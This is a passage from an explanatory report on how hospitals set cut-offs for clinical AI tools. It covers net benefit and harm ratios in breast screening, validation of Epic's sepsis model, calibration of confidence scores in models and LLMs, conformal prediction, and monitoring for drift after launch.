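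Vickers and colleagues tried this on 740 men who had biopsies, 192 of whom had cancer. At a cut-off of 25%, their model had a net benefit of 0.117, equivalent to finding 11.7 cancers per 100 men with no unneeded biopsies. By the same formula, biopsying every man has a net benefit of 0.013. They suggested that most men's cut-offs would lie between 10% and 40%, and across that range the model did better than biopsying every man or biopsying none.

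A decision curve can show that a model is worth using, but not which cut-off to use. Choosing the point with the highest net benefit would be a mistake, because each point on the curve is calculated with a different harm ratio.

The method also works for sending cases to a reviewer. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses it for a model that refers breast samples to an expert or for further tissue tests. The paper considers cut-offs from 5% to 30%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and at 30% only 2.3 times. Over most of that range, the model had a higher net benefit than referring every sample or none, though this result comes from one dataset of 569 samples.

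Researchers overestimate a model's net benefit if they calculate it on the patients they used to build the model. Vickers and colleagues describe a model built from 20 random numbers for each of 500 patients, 10% of whom have the outcome it is meant to predict. On those patients, the model would typically rank someone with the outcome above someone without it 70% of the time, although on new patients it could do no better than 50%.

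### Inferring the harm ratio from current practice

A hospital could also estimate the harm ratio from how its radiologists already behave. Radiologists who recall more women find more cancers, but each additional cancer takes more false recalls than the one before. If experienced radiologists stop recalling women at the best point, the number of false recalls they accept to find one more cancer shows how much worse they consider a missed cancer than a false recall.

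In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023), Fan, Thompson and colleagues, most of them researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, took a ratio of 162 for American screening from earlier work. They estimated a ratio of 111 for European programmes, where two radiologists read each mammogram, and applied it to a Norwegian simulation in which an AI system removed the lowest-scoring mammograms before anyone read them. The table converts the rates they used into numbers per 100,000 examinations.

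| Share ruled out | Cancers detected | Women recalled | False recalls avoided per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 610 | 3,200 | – |
| 30% | 600 | 2,600 | 59 |
| 50% | 580 | 2,100 | 36 |
| 70% | 530 | 1,200 | 24 |

The last column never reaches 111, so by this standard every option is worse than having radiologists read everything. The published rates are rounded, which makes the 59 especially rough. The sum also leaves out the value of the radiologists' time. Fan and colleagues found that ruling out 70% of examinations lowered their measure of utility by only about 10%, and suggested that the reading saved might make up for small losses.

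The weak point is the assumption that radiologists already strike the right balance. An American radiologist may recall a woman partly for fear of a lawsuit, and the 162 would then include a harm to the doctor. The ratio also doesn't vary with differences between patients, such as age or breast density.

### Counting missed cancers with Mirai

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, consider such ratios hard to define and justify, so they count missed cancers and avoided readings directly. They used 114,229 mammograms from one American centre, 864 of them from examinations followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. Mirai, an open-source model, gave each mammogram a risk score. They then simulated removing every mammogram that scored at or below a cut-off from the radiologists' workload.

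Bernstein and colleagues use four main measures:

- The caseload reduction rate is the share of mammograms that radiologists no longer read.
- The gross false omission rate is the share of ruled-out cases with cancer.
- The net false omission rate counts only the ruled-out cancers that radiologists had caught in ordinary practice.
- The adjusted net rate also subtracts extra cancers that radiologists might find in the remaining mammograms, since they would have fewer to read and more of those would show cancer.

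| | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms ruled out | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them (gross) | 49 (0.12%) | 223 (0.26%) |
| Cancers that radiologists had caught (net) | 30 (0.07%) | 141 (0.17%) |
| Additional missed cancers if radiologists find 30% of those they used to miss (adjusted) | 0 | 121 (0.14%) |

The gross figure overstates the harm, because radiologists had also missed 82 of the 223 cancers. Even counting only the cancers radiologists had caught, the higher cut-off is a much worse trade-off. Raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.20 saves radiologists another 44,093 readings but misses another 111 of those cancers, or about one for every 400 readings saved.

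The 0.20 cut-off comes from maximising Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This method also implies a harm ratio. The data include 131 mammograms without cancer for each one with it, so maximising J treats one missed cancer as no worse than sending 131 healthy women's mammograms to a radiologist. If each takes a minute to read, that is a little over two hours of work, plus any false recalls that follow, and a screening programme would probably struggle to openly defend missing a cancer to avoid it.

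The 0.05 cut-off assumes that radiologists would find 30% of the 129 cancers they had missed among the remaining mammograms, which would more than offset the 30 cancers lost to AI rule-out. Bernstein and colleagues describe the 30% as hypothetical. If the true figure were 10%, the cut-off would have to drop to about 0.03 to avoid an overall increase in missed cancers, and radiologists would save only 21% of readings. If it were 70%, the cut-off could rise to 0.09 and radiologists would save 53%. They propose measuring the figure by having radiologists read the same images with and without AI rule-out.

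Even if the totals balanced, some women whose cancer a radiologist would have found would get a normal result, while other women would benefit from closer reading.

### Targets and defaults

Breast screening studies have set their cut-offs in several other ways. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million examinations and recorded how each study set its cut-off.

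| Source of the cut-off | Studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, usually on other data | 4 | a value expected to label about 4% of mammograms positive |
| Vendor's default | 3 | the vendor's own yes-or-no setting, unchanged |
| Chosen to hit a target | 2 | the lowest score among cancers that radiologists had caught |
| Tuned on internal validation data | 1 | separate limits for normal and suspicious scans |
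| Tuned on the test data | 1 | a score of 30.44, which maximised Youden's J |
| No cut-off | 2 | radiologists simply saw the score and marks |

Tuning on the test data is the least trustworthy of these methods. Choosing a cut-off to meet a target is easier to defend, if the target is the right one. In an American simulation, Yala and colleagues set the cut-off to keep every cancer that radiologists had caught in the validation data. On new mammograms, it missed one of 173 cancers. In a Swedish simulation, the cut-off was set to remove about half of all examinations, and the number of detected cancers fell from 127 to 121.

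Across the studies that used AI to decide which mammograms needed reading, and by how many radiologists, cancer detection was almost the same as in ordinary practice. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this to cut-offs designed to preserve each programme's existing sensitivity. To that extent, the similar detection rates reflect how the cut-offs were chosen, and they are weaker evidence of how well the AI would perform with a cut-off chosen mainly to save work.

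Small changes in the cut-off can have large effects. In a Danish study that the review includes, Elhakim and colleagues simulated AI as one of two readers on 257,671 mammograms. They tested two cut-offs only 0.14 apart on a ten-point scale, one matching a radiologist's sensitivity and the other a radiologist's specificity. With the lower cut-off, screening found about 100 more cancers but recalled about 1,700 more women. Disagreements needing a further opinion rose by 78% with the lower cut-off and by 38% with the higher one.

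Developers of early-warning systems often choose a cut-off that meets a target sensitivity. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a system whose software had an alert cut-off of 0.72 that nobody had derived from data. Only 621 of 160,748 monitoring periods reached it, and the system caught 4.3% of the periods that preceded a patient's deterioration. Reaching 90% sensitivity required a far lower cut-off, which produced about 12 alerts for each true one before the developers merged repeated alerts about the same patient.

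A hospital that buys a vendor's model can still choose its own cut-off. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), Stanford Hospital tested a vendor's 100-point score on 6,232 of its own patients and set the alert at 65. At that level, the system caught about one in five deteriorations, and about the same share of its alerts were correct. Convenience also influences many clinical cut-offs. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* argues that easily remembered cut-offs can harm patients whose values fall between the round number and the statistically best cut-off.

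### Cut-offs set by staff capacity

A hospital can instead start with the number of alerts its staff can answer and choose the cut-off that produces that number. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto shows clinicians how many alerts to expect at several cut-offs before they choose one. In a hypothetical example covering ten months and 205 patients at risk, a high cut-off produces about 7 alerts a month, of which just over half are correct, and identifies 39 of the patients. A lower cut-off produces about 49 alerts a month, of which a third are correct, and identifies 154.

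The better cut-off depends on what happens after an alert. If the alert recommends a consultation with scarce palliative care specialists, they may be able to handle only 7 a month. If the patient's own team checks each alert first, 49 a month may be manageable, but that team takes on the extra work.

Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, took a similar approach when it piloted a warning system at two California hospitals. Dummett, Adams and colleagues report in *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (2016) that the alert went off when a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reached 8%. Staff had to evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each one who would deteriorate, which clinicians considered acceptable. The system caught only about 25% of deteriorations, so the hospitals kept all their usual ways of calling for help.

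A system with such low sensitivity can still be useful. After extending the system to 21 hospitals, Kaiser Permanente reported 16% lower mortality among patients who reached the alert level than among similar patients for whom the system was not active. The hospitals adopted the system at different times and did not randomly assign patients. The comparison also can't show whether 8% was the best cut-off.

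Other safeguards can make a strict cut-off easier to accept. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* (2026) describes an emergency department tool designed to limit false alerts because staff have little time to check them. Separate rules can pick up patients the model misses by looking for signs such as treatment with naloxone, an overdose antidote, before the patient reached hospital.

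*From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) proposes agreeing on an alert budget before developers train the model. In its example, a system scores 20 intensive care patients six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If staff will tolerate two alerts a day, no more than 1.7% of scores can trigger one. If staff also want at least one in three alerts to be useful, a model that cannot meet that target within the alert budget is unsuitable for the unit, however high its overall accuracy. Scoring patients less often, or blocking repeat alerts for some hours, also reduces the number of alerts without changing the cut-off.

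A cut-off set by staffing can hide a judgment about how harmful a missed error is. In the invented example, a hospital with enough staff for only 100 reviews a day acts as if a missed error were no worse than the work of about 17 reviews. If its clinicians believe a missed error is as bad as the work of 100 reviews, the next 200 reviews would prevent harm equal to the work of 1,200. That is a strong argument for more reviewers, but the hospital will miss it if it assumes that the number of reviews it can staff is the safe number.

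### Who decides

Using any cut-off that lets some outputs through unreviewed means accepting some misses, whether a developer enters it as a number or writes it into a language model's prompt. Data can show how many errors to expect at each setting, but someone still has to decide how many are acceptable. Bernstein and colleagues leave that decision to a wider group because it involves the law, staffing, patients' preferences and the institution's tolerance of risk. In Toronto the clinical team chooses the cut-off, and Kaiser Permanente set up a working group on workload and thresholds. A hospital that keeps a vendor's default accepts the vendor's judgment about how many errors are acceptable, possibly without knowing what that judgment was.

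Wynants and colleagues note that physicians and patients tend to weigh the harms differently, and that patients' views ultimately matter more. A man considering a biopsy can hear his estimated risk and apply his own cut-off, but a woman whose mammogram is ruled out by a system cannot, because the programme has already applied one cut-off to everybody.

In *Australian women's judgements about using artificial intelligence to read mammograms* (2023), 50 women in eight discussion groups wanted clear responsibility for decisions and the ability to contest them. Patients and clinicians could contest a cut-off of 0.05 more easily if they were given an estimate that it would miss 30 cancers that radiologists had caught and reduce the number of readings by 41,127.

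Even experts with the same evidence may not keep agreeing on a cut-off. In 2013, American cardiology guidelines lowered the risk level at which doctors should offer treatment to prevent heart disease, and a later US task force raised it.

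## Whether the confidence score can be trusted at a new hospital

A cut-off of 2% or 10% makes sense only if the system's scores are probabilities, and many are not. Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software for American hospitals, supplies a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. However high the cut-off, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.

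Such a score can still be useful because it ranks patients by risk. The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random patient with the illness scores higher than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than random, and 1 means it is perfect. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though a stated risk of 60% would become 30%.

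Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The scores only need to rank cases correctly if a hospital sets its cut-off by the number of alerts its staff can answer, but they also need to be well calibrated if it sets the cut-off by weighing a missed case against a wasted review.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

A reliability diagram shows calibration. To draw one, a hospital sorts past outputs with known answers into groups by confidence. Each group becomes a point, with its average stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of its outputs that were right on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

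Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ ÷ n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of outputs in group m, and n is the total. An invented system with 1,000 outputs might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
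| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 percentage points, usually written as 0.09.

A low ECE can be misleading when an illness is rare. The sepsis model at Mass General Brigham had an ECE of 0.05, but only 2.9% of hospital visits involved sepsis. A useless model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a lower ECE, 0.029. Dutta and colleagues describe the sepsis model's calibration as relatively poor.

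Recalibration replaces each score with the share of outputs at that score that the hospital has found to be correct. In the invented example, a stated 95% becomes 85%. With a cut-off of 90%, all 500 outputs in that group would then go to a clinician, including the 75 that are wrong.

A common method fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

ln[p′ ÷ (1 − p′)] = a + b × ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

The original probability is p and the corrected one is p′. Changing a raises or lowers every estimated risk, and a value of b between 0 and 1 makes the estimates less extreme. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it allows any curve that never falls as the score rises, but it needs more data and can fit noise in a small sample. Neither method puts a lower-scoring patient above a higher-scoring one, so recalibration can't fix a model that ranks patients badly.

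### The same score in a different population

Suppose a model is well calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients have an illness, and it estimates a patient's risk at 30%. The odds of illness were 1 to 9 before accounting for the patient's findings and 3 to 7 afterwards, so the findings multiplied the odds by about 3.9. At a hospital where the illness is more or less common, the same findings multiply different starting odds.

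| Share of patients with the illness | True risk for a patient with a stated 30% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 25% | 56% |

A rule that alerts at 10% would flag this patient at the first of these hospitals, although the patient's true risk there is below 10%. If prevalence is the only difference between hospitals, adjusting a in the formula above corrects every score. But the calculation assumes that patients with the illness look the same at both hospitals, and that patients without it do too. Intensive care patients without sepsis often have abnormal blood pressure and failing organs, so these findings are weaker evidence of sepsis in intensive care.

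The results from Mass General Brigham fit this explanation. The model's AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Easy cases also raised the AUROC for whole visits, which was 0.89. About 68% of visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

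### Validation and the Epic sepsis model

A developer normally first tests a model on patients held back from its training. These patients usually come from the same hospitals as the training data, with the same recording habits and definition of the illness, so the test can't reveal problems with any of those. The next step, external validation, is to test the model at hospitals that had no part in building it.

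Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

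Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis cases and counted each as beginning when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the model had in effect learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. He said Epic's definition meant little to patients or hospitals, but he did not call its analysis faulty. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it got credit for detecting sepsis that a doctor already suspected.

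A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model was less accurate at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Unlike the first, it uses a large set of decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own past patients. Mass General Brigham ran it silently from March to August 2024, before deciding whether to use it. The model scored every adult in hospital every 15 minutes, but clinicians never saw the scores. Silent running tests a model on live data, including any delays and gaps, without affecting treatment.

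Dutta and colleagues compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition used to train the model, and 0.94 and 0.85 under the other two. There were 2,366 cases under the strictest definition and 5,832 under the loosest, so the probability of sepsis at any given score depends heavily on which definition a hospital chooses.

After silent running, a hospital moves to prospective use, in which staff see the alerts and act on them. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the second version across 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had trained it on local patients. The sepsis rates in the table omit patients the study excluded.

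| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would miss more patients than it intended, probably many more. Prevalence does not explain all the differences between hospitals. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, which should have made Michigan's alerts more reliable, but they were right less often. The model wrongly flagged 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis, compared with 4% of MetroHealth's. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis acquired outside hospital, which was more common at Emory and MetroHealth, is easier to detect.

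The second version was better than the first at all four systems, where the old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own tests had given the new model 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the vendor's figures were reasonably accurate. The results are less impressive for staff because the model can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The study excluded 30% of sepsis patients at Michigan for this reason, and counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

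The table also counts each hospital stay once, although the median Michigan patient received 93 scores. If each score above the cut-off counted as a separate warning about the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 warnings for each correct one. These accuracy figures don't measure whether the alerts come early enough to help.

Prospective use makes a model's accuracy harder to measure. An alert may prompt a doctor to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and this study's definition of sepsis relies on both, so some alerts could help create the diagnoses that make them appear correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which is some reassurance, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. With other illnesses, the bias can run the opposite way if prompt treatment prevents the event and makes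 a useful alert look like a false alarm.

Every stage should include subgroup checks, because a good average can hide poor results for some patients. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those linked to how common sepsis was in each group. Such checks are less informative when a group is small. At Mass General Brigham, patients recorded as multiracial or of another race had only 36 cases of sepsis, too few to rule out a substantial difference.

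As of August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the first version of its sepsis model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one. A pooled analysis of outside studies put the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of those studies concerned its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the new model, but the result is still relevant to patients at hospitals that have not switched.

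### Confidence in language models

Free text from a language model comes with no confidence score that a clinician can see, so developers have to obtain one. They can prompt the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. They can use token probabilities, which the model computes for each possible next word or piece of a word. Or they can ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 variants of these methods for medical consultations.

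Asking the model how confident it is is the easiest method, because it needs no access to the model's inner workings. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) calls this the most practical option but notes that the numbers are poorly calibrated unless the model gets further training. One training method, ConfTuner, penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.90 if the model stated 95% confidence and 0.36 if it stated 60%.

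Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, gave nine models 2,522 questions from American medical licensing exams. The models' typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, even though the weakest got only 56.5% of the questions right. Token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones for all nine models. The strongest model, GPT-4o, got 89% right, and its published rates give roughly these results per 1,000 answers:

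| Signal used to select answers for review | Answers reviewed | Errors among them | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 384 | 81 | 29 |
| Token probability | 283 | 96 | 14 |

Using token probability to choose which answers to review catches more errors with about a quarter less reviewing. But the cut-offs were chosen using the same questions they were tested on, so the results are likely to be somewhat worse on new ones. The token probability cut-off rounds to 100%, and answers below it were right only 66% of the time, so a clinician who took a token probability of 97% at face value would be badly misled.

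Token probabilities are harder to use outside exams. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, but a diagnosis in free text can have many wordings, and the model divides its probability among them. Some vendors also don't provide token probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024.

Newer models report confidence that is closer to their actual accuracy, at least on exam questions. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties.

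| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, so a hospital can't infer a model's calibration from its accuracy. The average expected calibration error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Some of the variation may be chance, because a model that is right 90% of the time could easily score 87% or 93% on 100 questions.

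A model that reports 60% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, but it is underconfident. So an ECE of 0.10 doesn't imply that at least one recommendation in ten is confidently wrong, although Boie and colleagues interpret it that way.

A low ECE is also not enough for routing. A model that gives 90% confidence for every answer and gets 90% right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help reviewers choose which answers to check. This may partly explain why GPT-5 looks good in the table while *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant link between ChatGPT-5's stated confidence and its accuracy.

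Good calibration on exam questions is also weak evidence of good calibration on other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best ECE in the table, 0.060, but in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, the confidence it stated with its first answer had an ECE of 0.340. Running each case 20 times and using the share of answers that agreed as the confidence score reduced this only to 0.304. The same method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ECE slightly more, from 0.208 to 0.168. However, a model can make the same mistake 20 times, and the repeated runs multiply the computing cost of each case.

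The most worrying errors are serious ones made with high confidence. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, older models answered patients' questions about radiology, and 88.4% of the answers with the worst accuracy rating came with high confidence. The share ranged from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. A rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a clinician would have missed most of these answers.

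Researchers have not settled which confidence measure is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites some studies that favour stated confidence, others that favour token probabilities and others that favour agreement. It shows that the ranking can change with how the measures are compared, even when the answers are identical. A hospital should therefore test the measures on its own task, with the exact prompt and model version it plans to use.

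### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which gives a list of possible diagnoses for each patient, doesn't need the model's probabilities to be calibrated.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past scans with known diagnoses and wants its lists to include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. For each scan, it calculates

s = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis

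A high s means the model did badly on that scan. The hospital sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. In general, with n past cases and an accepted miss rate of α, it takes the value in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. If the 90th value is 0.85, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. A scan with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 20% for heart failure and 10% for neither would get a list containing pneumonia and heart failure.

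The method works because the new value of s is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 earlier values, provided the new patient comes from the same population as the earlier ones. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the 90th-lowest earlier value, and the list then contains the true diagnosis. A poor model still meets the target, but its lists are longer and less useful.

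The 90% is an average over all patients, so accuracy can be much lower for a small group. Among 1,000 patients, the lists might include the right diagnosis for 880 of the 950 with common conditions but only 20 of the 50 with a rare one. The overall rate would still be 90%, even though the lists would omit the right diagnosis for 60% of patients with the rare condition. Setting a separate cut-off for each condition fixes this if the hospital has enough past cases of each.

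The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases a hospital would most like to automate. Suppose the system releases a result without review whenever the list has only one diagnosis, and this happens for 400 of the 1,000 patients. All 100 permitted misses could be among those 400, which would make their error rate 25%. A hospital that wants to release single-diagnosis results without review has to measure the error rate for those results directly.

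A change in the patient population can break the guarantee. If the rare condition in the example rises from 5% to 30% of patients and nothing else changes, coverage falls from 90% to about 77%, but the lists look the same. The hospital can restore the guarantee with recent local cases, but only for patients who resemble those cases.

### Monitoring after launch

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time, often because the patients or the data have changed. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from Epic's first sepsis model jumped across 24 American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. A hospital can spot such a jump within days by counting alerts, without waiting for final diagnoses, but the count can't show whether the extra alerts are right.

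At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each week of the silent run and found no drift. This check is useful, but AUROC measures only how well the scores rank patients by risk. If sepsis became half as common, the AUROC could stay the same while every stated risk became too high, so a hospital should track calibration too.

Scores can change suddenly when a vendor retrains its model or replaces the language model behind a product, or when the hospital's laboratory changes a unit or a test name. After any such change, the hospital can rerun a fixed set of old cases with known answers and compare the scores. This will detect changes in the software, but the hospital needs recent cases to detect changes in its patients.

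Under selective review, recent cases can give a misleading error rate, because clinicians check only the outputs that the routing rule sends them. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a month. Clinicians review 1,000 of them and find 100 errors, while the 9,000 released outputs contain another 90 that nobody sees. The error rate among reviewed outputs is 10%, more than five times the true overall rate of 1.9%. If an update then doubles the unseen errors to 180, the rate among reviewed outputs stays at 10%, so the hospital's monthly report would not show the change.

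Ordinary incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. The Duke-Margolis health policy institute (2026) points out that patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but that clinical AI tools are largely invisible to them.

The remedy is to have clinicians check a random sample of the released outputs as well. If they check 10% of the 9,000 and find nine errors, each error stands for ten, and the estimated total is 100 + 9 × 10 = 190. After the update they would expect to find about 18, though chance could easily make it 12 or 24. The hospital can check a larger share of outputs where errors are more likely, for example half of those just beyond the cut-off and 5% of the rest. An error from the first group then counts as two and an error from the second as 20. The sample also suits recalibration, because a curve fitted only to referred cases has no data on the confident ones.

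### Comparing several models in real time

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a Stanford University policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), proposes checking each AI output as it appears, whereas audits find errors after the fact. The system it describes looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Five other models read the same scan as the hospital's main AI, and the share that agree with it is used as a measure of confidence. The hospital doesn't need access to the main AI's internals, which vendors usually keep closed.

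*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the brief, used 2,919 scans and a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The radiologist would get a low-confidence warning if the product reported a bleed and no more than two of the five models agreed, or if it reported no bleed and all five disagreed.

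Fang and colleagues calculated how much accuracy could improve if radiologists corrected the errors that these warnings flagged. They compared that gain with the share of false alarms, which are warnings about correct outputs.

| Scans with a bleed | Gain when AI reports a bleed | False alarms | Gain when AI reports no bleed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
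| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Warnings about reported bleeds look worthwhile at every prevalence, especially where bleeds are rare and the product's positive results are often wrong. For scans that the product calls clear, the benefit of warnings nearly disappears at 15% prevalence, and at 5% the false alarms outweigh it. The three prevalence levels are close to those in Stanford's emergency, inpatient and outpatient settings, so one hospital could need different warning rules in different departments. The gains are upper estimates because radiologists will not correct every error after a warning.

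All five models agreed with the product on 1,617 scans, but they were all wrong on 138 of those (8.5%), usually because the bleed was very faint or something else looked like one. Those 138 scans make up almost a quarter of the product's 592 errors. Radiologists find the same kinds of scan difficult, so if they had to follow a rule to check less carefully when the models agreed, they would pay less attention to some of the scans that need it most.

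A hospital could also track the average agreement among the five models each month to detect drift early. But training these models requires thousands of labelled scans, and a new scanner could make them less accurate along with the main product. If they all began to make the same mistakes, agreement would stay high, and the hospital would discover the problem only by having radiologists read a sample of the scans on which the models agreed.

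## What happened when breast screening routed cases by AI score

Breast screening offers the best evidence on what happens when an AI score decides how many people read an image. Programmes screen so many women that a study can collect enough cancers to compare two ways of reading, even though about one woman in 100 or fewer has a cancer found at any one screen. Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so researchers can compare AI routing with a demanding standard and try removing the second reading. Cancers that everyone misses also tend to be found later, some as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one.

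Screening misses many cancers even with two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. But not every interval cancer results from a reading mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and none in the other 82, so more careful reading could have caught only about a third of these cancers at screening.

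The four main studies appear below in order of how much reading the AI removed.

| Study | Country | Women | Who read the low-scoring mammograms | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | UK | 10,889 | Two readers, as usual | Same women, before and after an extra review |
| PRAIM | Germany | 461,818 | Two radiologists, one or both of whom could see a "normal" tag | Radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI |
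| MASAI | Sweden | 105,934 | One radiologist | Random assignment |
| Córdoba trial | Spain | 31,301 | Nobody, under the AI strategy | Both strategies on the same women |

### An extra review in Aberdeen

GEMINI used AI to select mammograms for an extra review. According to de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read each mammogram as usual and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against recall but the AI flagged the case for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram with the suspicious areas outlined.

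This happened for 1,345 women, or 12.4%. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by ordinary reading. Of the extra recalls, 20% led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the centre's usual rate of 22%. Four of the 11 cancers had already gone to a third reader during ordinary screening, so at least some of the misses were errors of judgment about mammograms that had already been questioned.

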